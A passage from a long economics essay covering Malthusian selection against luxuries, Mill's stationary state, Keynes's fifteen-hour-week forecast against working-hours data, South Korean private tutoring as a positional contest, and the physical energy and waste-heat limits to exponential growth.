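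Craftsmen who made luxuries could also divide up their work more finely than farmers, and could profit from keeping an invention secret. It is very unlikely that luxuries and bread improved at the same rate for thousands of years.

Wu's explanation is selection between groups. People tend to move from places with plenty of food but few luxuries to places with more luxuries, and they bring their methods and tastes with them. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths in the cities of northern Europe exceeded births by 0.33% a year, but the cities still grew by 0.32% a year because people moved in from the countryside. Conquest also spreads the methods of groups that concentrate on food, since a group that puts its resources into food and soldiers can overrun one that puts them into luxuries.

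Wu simulated 100 neighbouring regions in which methods for making luxuries tended to improve twice as fast as methods for making bread. Average living standards rose about tenfold in ten thousand years when no migrants carried their methods between regions. The upward trend disappeared when migrants did so, even if only about one person in a thousand moved each year to a neighbouring region twice as rich. When people copied only methods better than their own, living standards still rose slowly before levelling off.

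Chinese history has examples of both strategies. During the Warring States period, the kingdom of Qin punished commerce, restricted entertainment and rewarded farming, and went on to conquer its six rivals. More than a thousand years later, Song China had large coal mines, a huge iron industry and an income per head of about 1,500 dollars in 1990 prices, roughly three times what Maddison assumed for most ancient societies. Song paid the neighbouring state of Liao a yearly tribute, which brought more than 120 years of peace, and several generations lived well. Then the Jurchens, a people from further north, conquered Liao, and two years later they took the Song capital.

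Wu calls the theory a tautology. If a luxury is by definition something that benefits individuals at the expense of their group's growth, competition between groups is bound to hold it back. The simulations cannot settle how strongly it did so, because their results depend on how readily migrants' methods replace local ones. But *Entertaining Malthus*, which Wu wrote with three co-authors, argues that living standards could have kept improving even while food stayed at subsistence, according to its abstract in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*.

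Wu suggests that both could be true, because some luxuries matter only to one culture. Nobody moves to a village for its style of religious singing unless they already care about it, so migration does not dilute the singing. This could explain why poor societies had such varied and elaborate cultures. However, the village would still be vulnerable to attack if time spent rehearsing left it with fewer soldiers.

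Other goods both please their owners and strengthen the group. Wu's example is education, which at first took resources away from having more children. Later it gave European states engineers and scientists, and it stopped being a luxury in Wu's sense.

### Choosing how many heirs to have

Malthus's farmers could limit their numbers only roughly, by delaying marriage. John Stuart Mill hoped that people would learn to limit their numbers more precisely. An agent with full control over its reproduction could in principle keep any income it liked. For example, if everyone in the valley spent only 4% of their income on children, the population would settle at 10 adults with 100 sacks each.

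This only works if everyone does it. Suppose the valley's 560 or so adults, who spend 30% of their income on children, farm the land in common, and one of them starts spending 40%. Whatever the harvest, that adult's descendants will have a third more children per head than everyone else, as long as they also spend 40%. After 22 generations, or around 600 years, they will be half the population, and income will eventually return to 10 sacks. The AI systems that Millidge worries about could copy themselves far faster than people reproduce, so they would have much less time to enjoy a surplus.

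Modern birth rates are low, but they may not stay low. Collins (2015) found that, in an evolutionary model of economic growth, an economy that had reached modern growth could return to a Malthusian state.

Private land changes the result. If each of the 560 adults owns a separate plot and leaves it only to their own descendants, the larger family has just one plot to divide. That plot supports 1.8 adults at 10 sacks per head, so the family stops growing at that size, while everyone else still has 13.3 sacks each.

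Between these two extremes, land goes partly to whoever has more people. In *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, Chu (2022) modelled two groups of foragers in which the larger occupies more land. Both groups survive if a 1% increase in one group's population relative to its rival's increases its relative share of land by less than 1%. If its relative share of land increases by a full 1%, the group that reproduces more readily can drive the other to extinction.

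Suppose one group in the valley spends 30% of its income on children and the other spends 40%. If a group's land relative to the other's increases by 0.5% for each 1% increase in its relative population, the group with smaller families ends up with 36% of the land. If it increases by 0.9%, that group ends up with only about 0.6%. In both cases its members still have 13.3 sacks each, a third more than their rivals, but in the second case there are very few of them.

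## Mill's and Keynes's forecasts of an end to accumulation

Mill agreed with Malthus that a growing population would use up any gain. But he thought that if people limited their numbers, they could live better in an economy that had stopped growing than they did in Victorian England. He expected growth to reach a limit, after which people would turn to enjoying what they had. Eighty years later, John Maynard Keynes also forecast an end to accumulation, but he expected it to come because people would have enough and lose interest in getting more. He gave figures and a date, around 2030, which makes his forecast much easier to check than Mill's.

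### Mill's stationary state

Mill described this economy in a short chapter of *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He assumed that wealth could not grow for ever. He thought the richest countries would stop growing very soon if they made no more technical improvements and stopped sending capital abroad. Earlier economists had dreaded this. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live pinched lives in an economy without growth. Mill replied that workers determined to keep an established standard of comfort could do so with or without growth. Without growth, they might even be more careful about having children, since everyone would see that a new worker could get a job only by taking over someone else's.

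Mill disliked the alternative, in which people spent their lives "trampling, crushing, elbowing" one another to get on. He thought the best state for human beings was one in which nobody was poor, nobody wanted to be richer, and nobody feared being pushed back by others pushing forward. To move towards this, he suggested limiting what anyone could inherit to enough for a modest independence. Inventions would continue, but they would shorten the working day. He doubted that machines had yet shortened anyone's, and in the United States they may not have. Whaples cites an estimate that annual working hours there rose by around 10% over the nineteenth century.

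Mill also conceded part of the treadmill argument, writing that a country must not fall much behind its neighbours in production and accumulation if it is to stay independent. He did not say how far behind was too far. If a country stopped growing while equally rich neighbours grew at 2% a year, it would have half their output after 35 years and a seventh after a century. It could stop safely only if its neighbours stopped at about the same time, or if they could not use their extra output to conquer it.

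### Keynes's forecast

Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) came out early in the Great Depression, which he treated as a passing difficulty. He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He concluded that this could solve the economic problem, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population, but both later occurred.

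To illustrate compound interest, Keynes traced Britain's foreign investments back to £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth had invested out of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. He estimated that these investments earned about 6.5% a year, and that Britons spent half of the return and reinvested the rest. At 3.25% a year, the original sum grew to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. If the entire return had been reinvested, the sum would have grown to about £150 trillion, provided there was enough to invest in.

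Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative needs to explain why he thought people would stop wanting more. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. Keynes admitted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, and then to prefer to put their energy into something other than earning.

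Keynes offered the fifteen-hour week as a remedy for restlessness. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work at all, but that three hours a day would content them. Similar forecasts were common at the time, including ones by the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, doubts that Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as a firm prediction for 2030, because Keynes described a gradual change that might take ages. On Bibow's reading, the change would be complete when investment only replaced worn-out capital, as it does in Becker's stationary state.

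Keynes also expected morals to change. People would consider it "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" to love money as a possession rather than as a means of enjoying life. He had in mind people who always postpone enjoyment, who love not their cat but its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. He illustrated this with a tailor from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. The tailor comes to collect a debt of £2,000, and his customer offers to make it £4,000 if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year, and will keep agreeing until he dies.

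Keynes expected some people to keep accumulating wealth even in an age of plenty, but thought everyone else could simply stop applauding them. Under the treadmill argument, they are harder to ignore. In Becker's economy, the most patient household ends up with all the capital, although the others keep their wages. People working a fifteen-hour week might not mind that, provided the wealthy household could not use its fortune to take anything else from them.

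### How the forecast has done

Incomes have grown about as Keynes expected. Crafts, in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), finds that British output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, with nearly two decades of the forecast left. In *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of essays on the forecast edited by Pecchi and Piga, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculates that living standards worldwide rose roughly fourfold between 1950 and 2000 alone, weighting each country's growth rate by its population. But Keynes said little about poorer countries, and many were still far from solving what he called the economic problem. In 2000, average output per person outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was below the American level of a century earlier.

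No country has reached Keynes's fifteen-hour week, which would come to 780 hours a year. Crafts estimates that British men worked 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of about a quarter. Reaching Keynes's figure would have required a fall of more than two thirds. The table gives more recent OECD figures for both sexes, from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

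| Country | Hours per worker, 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | Weekly average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | 31.1 |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | 34.5 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | 25.6 |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | 28.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | 29.1 |

The weekly averages spread each year's work over 52 weeks, including holidays. All the figures include part-time workers and are better for following one country over time than for comparing countries. If each country continued at its average pace since 1985, Germany would reach 780 hours a year in a little over 90 years and the United States in about 700 years.

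Keynes had some reason to expect a faster fall. Zilibotti cites estimates by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns that hours per worker fell by almost 30% between 1870 and 1930 in both Europe and the United States. But even if their hours had kept falling at that rate, British men would be working about 27 hours a week in 2031.

Hours per worker also don't show how much paid work a whole society does, because many more women now have jobs. Gethin and Saez (2025), in *Global Working Hours*, studied labour surveys from 160 countries and found that in many of them, women's rising employment offset the fall in men's hours, so people aged 20 to 59 work about as much in total as they used to.

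The forecast looks more accurate over a whole lifetime. According to Crafts, a British man aged 20 in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. For a man aged 20 in 2011, the figure was 22.8%, mainly because he could expect 16.4 years of retirement instead of 4.7. The hours he could expect to spend outside paid work were 58% higher than in 1931. Crafts estimates that Keynes, who could not have foreseen how long people would live, would have predicted a 53% rise.

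That comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Longer lives add free hours even if nobody works any less, and men now spend more of their free time on housework, so leisure alone rose by only 42%. In Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast, a man in 2011 would do about 35,000 hours of paid work in his life, but he could actually expect to do 79,000. Zilibotti's rougher calculation, which covers both sexes, finds that Europeans work about twice the share of their lives that Keynes's figures imply, and Americans nearly two and a half times that share.

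Accumulation has not stopped. Rich countries have kept adding to their capital, and in Pecchi and Piga's collection Joseph Stiglitz puts China's saving rate at over 40%. American households did stop saving for a time. Their saving rate began to fall in the mid-1980s and was negative in 2005. But they were borrowing and spending more, which suggests they did not think they had enough.

Most output in rich countries nonetheless goes to consumption. Bibow puts private consumption alone at around 70% of output in the United States. British consumption per person grew almost as fast as output, reaching 4.7 times its 1931 level by 2011. If the treadmill argument described these economies, they would be investing far more. People have spent most of their output on goods and old age instead of the short working week Keynes forecast.

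Some of that consumption is a cost of earning. Axel Leijonhufvud, another contributor to Pecchi and Piga's book, gives the example of an American family's second car and the money and time its owners spend commuting. The car counts as consumption in national accounts, although the family may want it only to get to work.

### Why people kept working

Britain could have had a fifteen-hour week in 2011 and still produced about twice as much per person as in 1931, if everyone had cut their hours in the same proportion and output per hour had stayed at its actual 2011 level. Keynes did not make clear whether people would work fifteen hours and also live four to eight times better. Doing both would have required 13 to 26 times the 1931 output per hour, but British output per hour probably rose no more than sevenfold by 2011.

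Over a longer period, people have used nearly all the gain in productivity to get more goods rather than to work less. According to the World Inequality Database (2025), average output per hour worldwide rose from about €0.70 in 1800 to €16 in 2025, after adjusting for prices. Yearly working hours fell by only about a third, from 3,200 to 2,100. An average worker today could produce in 140 hours what an average worker in 1800 produced in a year.

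One explanation is that people found new things to want. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in Pecchi and Piga's collection, point to washing machines, television and mobile phones, and argue that people soon get used to whatever they buy. Leijonhufvud's figures for American consumer spending fit this explanation. Food fell from 26% of the total in 1930 to 14% in 2000, much as Keynes would have expected, but medical care rose from 3% to 15%. A longer life is an absolute need in Keynes's sense, and people may never feel they have lived long enough.

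People who live longer also need more savings for retirement. Crafts calculates that a man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed 1.6 times the savings of his counterpart in 1931 to live equally well until he died. Many people therefore had a good reason to work longer hours in middle age.

Becker and Rayo also argue that Keynes misjudged how people respond to higher pay. Higher wages make people richer, so they can take more time off, but each hour off then loses them more income. Keynes modelled the future on the English gentleman, whose income came from property and did not fall when he took time off. Becker and Rayo compare him to citizens of the Gulf states who live on oil revenues. They cite only hearsay that these citizens work three or four hours a day, which is close to Keynes's figure.

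High earners now have more to lose by stopping work. In British time-use diaries cited by Crafts, men with little education did 36 minutes more paid work a day than highly educated men in 1974, but 13 minutes less by 2014. Richard Freeman, also in Pecchi and Piga's book, adds that large differences in pay reward people for working long hours to win promotion, and that people work more in countries with more inequality. But unions and laws also limit hours in France and Germany, where pay is more equal, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of inequality.

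Rules seem to strongly affect how long people work. Gethin and Saez found that people aged 20 to 59 work fewer hours where taxes on labour are higher, but that this link disappears after accounting for regulation of working hours and the size of the formal sector. A law that sends everyone home early removes the risk that a worker who leaves early will lose a promotion to a colleague who stays.

A country that shortens its working week still faces competition from other countries. In 2006 the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen the working week at Volkswagen from 29 hours to 33 or 34 for no extra pay, in return for a promise to keep production in Germany. In May 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the country could not maintain its prosperity with a four-day week (Fortune, 2025).

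Freeman also thinks that Keynes underrated the pleasure of work. Many people would choose to work more than fifteen hours a week even if they did not need the money, and losing a job makes people unhappier than the lost income alone would explain. Pleasure can only be part of the explanation, since Britons over 65 report being more satisfied with life than people of working age. To the extent that people do work for pleasure, this is consistent with the claim that growth ends in spending, because they are already using their time on something they value.

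In his essay in the collection, Robert Frank agrees with Keynes that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but argues that people judge the quality of almost everything by comparison. A five-year-old Saab would have amazed drivers in 1935, yet its owner replaced it because newer cars were quieter. If Frank is right, most goods satisfy relative needs to some extent, and the standard for satisfying the needs that Keynes expected people to meet keeps rising.

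### If growth really stopped

A fivefold rise in income did not make people lose interest in getting more, which is strong evidence against Keynes's reason for expecting accumulation to end. Mill's reason remains untested, because rich economies are still growing and no modern economy has yet reached a lasting limit, such as a ceiling on the energy it can use.

At such a limit, some motives for working long hours would do little harm. People would still save for retirement, but total capital would not grow. With a steady population, the old would sell about as much as the young bought. New wants would arise more slowly if invention stopped. If it continued, as Mill expected, people would have to give up some old goods to get new ones. The habits that Becker and Rayo describe would also weaken, because people who stopped getting richer would have time to get used to what they had, although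 they would resent having less.

People would still gain by working long hours, since an hour's work would buy as much as it had the year before. How much they worked might then depend on where their income came from. If most income became rent, as Trammell and Patel expect in the very long run, those who owned the land and energy could live at leisure, like Keynes's gentlemen. People who owned nothing would gain no leisure. Robert Solow warns in Pecchi and Piga's collection that if machines did almost all the work, workers could survive only by owning capital. Mill's limit on inheritance would matter much more in that economy than in his own.

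Competition for rank could become harsher if growth stopped. While incomes are rising, people can fall behind their neighbours and still live better than their parents did, but once total income is fixed, nobody can get richer unless someone else gets poorer. Frank describes parents who save too little for old age because they are bidding for houses near good schools. They would have the same reason to bid without growth, because half of all children would still go to schools in the bottom half.

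## Private tutoring in South Korea and competition for rank in rich societies

Parents who bid for houses near good schools want something that economic growth cannot make more plentiful. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value depends on having more or better than other people. He compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd where everyone else does the same and nobody sees better. As people get richer, food and clothing become easy to afford but places at the top do not, so Hirsch expected competition for those places to intensify. The desire for them is one of the relative needs that Keynes admitted might be insatiable.

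Korean universities fit the description. By one count, the number of students in higher education rose from 400,000 in 1989 to 733,000 in 2004, while the number at the three most prestigious universities rose only from 14,340 to 14,810.

### A game between two families

Suppose the Parks and the Jungs each have a child of equal ability, and both children want the last place at a university. Each family values the place at 100 million won, and tutoring costs 20 million. If neither child has a tutor, or both do, each has an even chance. If only one has a tutor, that child gets the place. The table gives each family's expected gain in millions of won.

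| | Jungs buy no tutoring | Jungs buy tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Parks buy no tutoring | Parks 50, Jungs 50 | Parks 0, Jungs 80 |
| Parks buy tutoring | Parks 80, Jungs 0 | Parks 30, Jungs 30 |

Whatever the Jungs do, the Parks are 30 million won better off if they buy tutoring, and the same is true of the Jungs. So both families pay, their children have the same even chance as before, and each family is 20 million won worse off than if neither had paid. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* describes the Korean market as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

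Doubling both families' incomes would not help. There would still be only one place, and they might now value it at 200 million won and pay 40 million for tutoring. This is the treadmill argument applied to rank instead of wealth, except that the loss need not compound. A family that refuses to compete may lose the place, but it keeps the 20 million won it would have spent on tutoring and can invest it.

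### What Korean families spend

South Korean households spent 27.5 trillion won on private education for schoolchildren in 2025, according to the official survey published in March 2026 and reported in The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026). Three quarters of pupils received private education, and their families paid an average of 604,000 won a month per child. Across all pupils, including those who received none, average monthly spending per child was 662,000 won in families earning at least 8 million won a month and 192,000 won in those earning less than 3 million.

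Poorer families nevertheless spend a larger share of their income on private education. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) found in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* that the poorest fifth of two-parent families spent 8.4% of their income per child, compared with 5.1% for the richest fifth.

Total spending on private tutoring fell by 5.7% in 2025, the first fall since 2020. The education ministry credited its own policies, but a teachers' federation quoted in The Financial News (2026) argued that stagnant incomes had left families unable to pay more. There were also fewer pupils, but between 2017 and 2024 the number of pupils had fallen from 5.73 million to 5.13 million while spending rose from 18.7 trillion won to over 29 trillion, according to 김 (2025), in *데이터로 보는 사교육*.

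The fall may not last. The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reported in November that households with unmarried children had 2.9% less disposable income but were spending 7.1% more on private education. Edaily's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026) describes a survey of Seoul parents who pay for tutoring. More than 80% said the cost caused them stress, but fewer than 5% planned to cut it.

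Over a longer period, spending on tutoring has roughly kept pace with incomes. Average monthly spending per pupil, including those without tutoring, rose from 242,000 won in 2009 to 458,000 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and Korean output per head also about doubled. Parents have kept buying tutoring as they have grown richer, but it takes up a small share of the economy, now about 1% of national output. Kim and Lee (2010), in *Private Tutoring and Demand for Education in South Korea*, put the share at 2.57% in 2006, when there were many more children, although the two figures may not cover quite the same spending.

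Private education takes time as well as money, with pupils spending an average of 7.1 hours a week on it. But some of the money is not used up. A state research institute found that anxious parents buy more expensive tutoring instead of more hours, according to Edaily's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026). When parents bid up the fees of a popular tutor who would have taught the same hours for less, the extra money passes to the tutor, who can spend it on something else.

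### Bans, a court ruling and curfews

A law that kept both the Parks and the Jungs from hiring tutors would save each family 20 million won without changing either child's chances. Korean governments have tried to do something like this since 1969, when they abolished middle school entrance exams. In 1974 they began assigning pupils in the largest cities to high schools by lottery. Tutoring kept growing, partly because parents wanted more individual teaching than the standardised schools offered.

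General Chun Doo-hwan banned private tutoring almost immediately after he took power in 1980. He wanted to give poor children an equal chance and spare parents the expense, according to a former tutor writing in the Cato Institute's *You'll Never Guess What South Korea Frowns Upon*. Many parents hired tutors illegally, and the tutors charged extra for the risk. The game suggests why parents would pay. If the Jungs obey the ban, a tutor turns the Park child's even chance into a certainty. That gain is worth 50 million won to the Parks, so they could pay two and a half times the old price and still break even.

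The government gradually relaxed the ban, letting university students give lessons from 1989 and pupils attend cram schools in term time from 1991. In April 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down what remained, ruling that it infringed parents' basic right to educate their children.

By then the industry was already large. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of cram schools rose from 381 to 14,043, and their enrolment from 118,000 to about 1.4 million. In surveys cited by the former tutor, the share of high-school pupils taking private lessons rose from 26% in 1980 to 50% in 1997. Tutoring therefore spread despite a partial ban, but these figures don't show how much the full ban reduced it before 1989. They also don't isolate the effect of the ruling. Kim and Lee found that spending was still rising very rapidly in the years after the ruling, but it had been rising before then too.

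Curfews on cram schools are easier to study because they differed between regions. A 2006 law strengthened local authorities' power to set a closing time, and by 2009 all of them had set one, mostly at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. or midnight. The government then pushed for 10 p.m. everywhere. *Hagwon Curfew Backsliding* (Kang, 2010) reported that councils outside Seoul refused. In 2011 and 2012, however, several regions adopted earlier closing times.

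*Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* compares regions that tightened their curfews with regions that did not, using survey data on 190,276 pupils from 2009 to 2012. It finds no significant fall in the money or time spent on tutoring. High-school pupils made more use of other kinds of tutoring, such as private lessons, which usually cost more. Cho and Choi also found no fall in high-school pupils' spending or hours, but pupils slept more and spent more leisure time online. Their tutoring had presumably moved to earlier in the day or to weekends. The curfew therefore seems to have given many teenagers some rest without changing the competition. Pupils from the most privileged families, however, did not change how they used their time.

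Kim and colleagues came to a different conclusion about middle-school pupils. Between 2009 and 2015, a 10 p.m. curfew on cram schools lowered tutoring spending among the richest 15% of families by roughly 9% to 14% compared with a midnight curfew. Poorer families then spent less too, although few of their children attended cram schools late at night. A 10% cut by the rich led the poorer half to reduce tutoring's share of their household spending by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6%.

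We would expect this if parents were trying to keep up with each other. But the effect on poorer families is not statistically significant once the estimate accounts for nationwide changes from year to year, and lower demand from the rich might also have made tutoring cheaper. The findings about the two age groups could both be right, since parents are probably least willing to cut back just before the university entrance exam.

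Kim and colleagues also built a model of how comparison affects family size. Women born between 1970 and 1975 have an average of 1.92 children in the model, and would have 2.45 if parents did not compare their children with other people's. In Malthus's valley, the families that spent most on raising children grew fastest, but here parents who compete by spending more on each child have fewer children. If children inherited their parents' indifference to rank, indifferent families would slowly become a larger share of the population.

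### How much people care about rank

Korean parents may want rank for the better jobs and useful contacts that a degree from a top university brings, rather than for its own sake. In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to separate the two motives by asking 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

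They cared much less about rank when the choice was about holidays. Given a choice between two weeks off while others had one and four weeks off while others had eight, only about a fifth chose the two weeks. Robert Frank argues that because of such differences, people spend too much on things that others judge by comparison, such as houses and cars, and take too little free time and save too little. This could partly explain why the fifteen-hour work week that Keynes predicted never arrived.

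Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied real spending rather than choices between imaginary salaries. They used a Dutch lottery that each week picks a random postcode, which has about 19 households on average. Every ticket-holder in the winning postcode gets €12,500 per ticket, and one also wins a BMW. Neighbours without a ticket win nothing, so comparing them with similar people elsewhere shows the effect of living near winners. About six months later, non-players who lived next door to winners had spent more on cars than other non-players.

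The study is good evidence that people's purchases affect their neighbours, but it does not prove that the neighbours were competing. Seeing a neighbour's new car might simply remind someone to replace an old one. Kuhn and colleagues also found no sign that living near winners made people less happy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that falling behind is a serious loss.

### Does tutoring teach anything?

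In the game, tutoring changes only who gets the place. Real tutoring might also teach children something useful, which would make part of the spending an investment. *Do Private Tutoring Expenditures Raise Academic Performance?* finds that the effect on Korean middle-school pupils is at most modest. By another estimate, spending 10% more on tutoring moves a pupil up by 0.67 percentile points. This measures rank rather than knowledge, and one pupil can rise in rank only if others fall.

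Even a small amount of learning matters over time. In Kim and colleagues' model, the best policy for today's parents would be a 22% tax on private education combined with a child allowance. It would cut education spending by 39% and raise births by 11%, but later generations would be less skilled and poorer. Parents may therefore be spending more than is good for them, but their grandchildren benefit from it. However, pupils may not be learning what employers need. Jones (2026) argues in *South Korea’s Education System Is Not Producing the Workers Its Economy Needs* that the race for top universities leaves firms short of skilled workers despite excellent test scores.

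People can also leave a contest they are losing and join another. Someone with an ordinary salary may be the best singer in a village choir. Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) describes how people sort themselves into groups in which they compare well. Every group still has someone at the bottom, who needs some other benefit from belonging to it. Frank suggested that this is partly why firms pay their least productive workers more than the value of what they produce, while the most productive accept less than the value of theirs in return for high standing.

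Having separate status rankings eases competition most when little besides status depends on them. A Korean teenager can ignore the university ranking and excel at climbing, but employers will still ask about the degree. The Asia Business Daily's *What If My Child Ends Up a Failure?* quotes a researcher who puts the chance of entering a "good university" at 4% and of getting a "good job" at 10%. More routes to a good job would weaken the competition even if parents cared about rank as much as before.

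### Winning by spending and winning by owning

Whether a contest for rank leads to spending depends on how people win it. Billionaires who compete to give the most lavish parties use up food, labour and materials, while those who compete for a higher place on a list of the richest people have to avoid using anything up.

Suppose each rival starts with a billion dollars and earns 5% a year after inflation. If they spend all their income on parties, each still has a billion dollars after 50 years. An expander who started with the same amount and spent nothing would have about 11.5 billion. Rivals in display therefore fall behind anyone who stays out of the contest, and if they start spending their capital, they eventually drop out.

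If the two compete to own the most, each has 11.5 billion after 50 years and they are still level. Although they don't threaten each other, neither can spend without falling behind. Competition for rank is therefore enough for the treadmill argument to hold, and they may never spend their wealth, because they want to own it. Their factories may still make goods for other people and raise wages, as in Becker's economy. But if everyone competed this way and machines did all the work, there might be nobody left who wanted the goods.

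Contests over a fixed stock of property could be less wasteful. If two landowners hold equal estates and no more land is for sale, either can spend all the rent on roses without losing rank. But rivals may use up resources rushing to reach land that nobody has claimed yet.

### When a contest for rank could cost little

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if machines could meet all their practical needs. They might keep striving to get ahead of others, however rich they became. But if everyone reduced their efforts in the same proportion, their ranking would not change, so people who cared only about rank would lose nothing by agreeing to this. Rivals who each spend 30% of their income on display could spend 1% instead and use the other 29% for other things.

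Such an agreement works only if people can tell who is breaking it. Korea's ban was hard to enforce partly because a tutor can work unseen in a family's home. Competition through display is easier to police, because a display has to be seen to win admiration. A contest over ownership is harder to police, because owners can hide assets and reveal them later.

People could also compete at something in which extra resources don't help. Bostrom discusses games as a source of purpose in a world without necessary work. A golfer cannot win by having a machine carry the ball to the hole, because the rules require a club. Golfers do pay for coaches, so a contest meant to use few resources would have to limit preparation as well. Two owners of whole planets could settle their rank with a chess match between programs running on identical small computers, if both wrote their programs in the same limited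 time with the same equipment. The match would use almost none of what they own, but the loser could still try to regain standing by building a larger palace. Whether that worked would depend on which achievement other people admired.

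## Energy use and computation against their physical ceilings

Building larger palaces takes more energy, and there is only so much energy to capture. Mill was sure that growth would reach a limit but could not say when. We can now use physics to estimate roughly when this would happen. If energy use keeps growing at its usual rate, it would reach its limit in only a few centuries on Earth and a few thousand years in the galaxy. Rivals might not stop competing then, because they could still try to take energy from one another.

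### From today's energy use to the Sun's whole output

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts). In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated how long energy use could keep growing at 2.3% a year. This is roughly the rate of the past century, and it keeps the arithmetic simple because energy use grows tenfold every hundred years.

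Murphy started from 18 terawatts. The table starts from 19 and also includes a slower growth rate of 1.3%, the rise in energy demand in 2025 according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

| Limit | Terawatts available | Years to reach it at 2.3% | Years at 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight striking Earth | 173,000 | 400 | 710 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,330 | 2,370 |
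| 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,430 | 4,330 |

Practical limits would come sooner. Murphy's blog, Do the Math, estimates that covering all land with 20% efficient solar panels would supply about 7,000 terawatts, but leave nowhere to grow food. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that level in around 260 years.

Fusion would not sustain growth for much longer either. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but less than 900 years if use grows by 2.3% a year.

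The last row of the table is impossible, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nachtrieb and Smith show how the speed of light would stop exponential growth much earlier. If a civilization spreads outwards as a sphere, its energy supply grows with the cube of its radius, so energy growth of 2.3% a year requires the radius to grow by about 0.77% a year. The edge has to move at the speed of light once the radius reaches 130 light-years, which happens after about 1,800 years on their figures for the density of stars. The growth rate then has to fall, and at a radius of 1,000 light-years the energy supply can grow by at most 0.3% a year.

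Data centres' electricity use is growing at a rate that cannot last. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it rose by 17% that year, and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 total at 485 terawatt-hours. After about 37 years of 17% annual growth, data centres would need as much energy as the whole world uses now. They would need all the sunlight striking Earth after 95 years, and the Sun's whole output after about 230.

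### Waste heat

On Earth, heat would become a problem before people ran short of sunlight to use. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm it by roughly a hundredth of a degree. This is negligible beside the warming from greenhouse gases, but if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would add about 3°C in 240 years.

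In a runaway greenhouse, warming adds water vapour to the air, which traps more heat until the oceans boil away. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculate that 2.3% growth would cause this in roughly 300 years. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, assume that people would tolerate 7°C of warming from all causes, and still find that economic growth of 2% a year would reach the limit within a few centuries at best.

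Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that boiling would come much sooner, in 67 years, by assuming growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI. However, they apply that rate to all the energy the world uses. If the growth started from the energy used by data centres alone, boiling would take about 105 years.

Solar power adds less heat than fusion because the sunlight would strike the Earth anyway. But panels are usually darker than whatever they cover, so they reflect less light back into space. If the Earth reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives at least 22 units of extra heat for every 100 units of power. At 2.3% growth, switching from fusion to solar power would delay a given amount of warming by only about 65 years. Moving industry into space would work better, as Abbot and Malani point out, and the Sun's output would be the next ceiling.

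### Growing richer on the same energy

Economies can also grow by producing more with each unit of energy. Abbot and Malani find that world output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and the population stayed constant, people could become more than three times as rich every century without using any more energy.

Whether growth would continue is very uncertain. In Abbot and Malani's model, the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When they set this parameter to 0.9, the economy never reaches the heat limit, but at 1.1 it does so in under 200 years. Nobody can measure the true value precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

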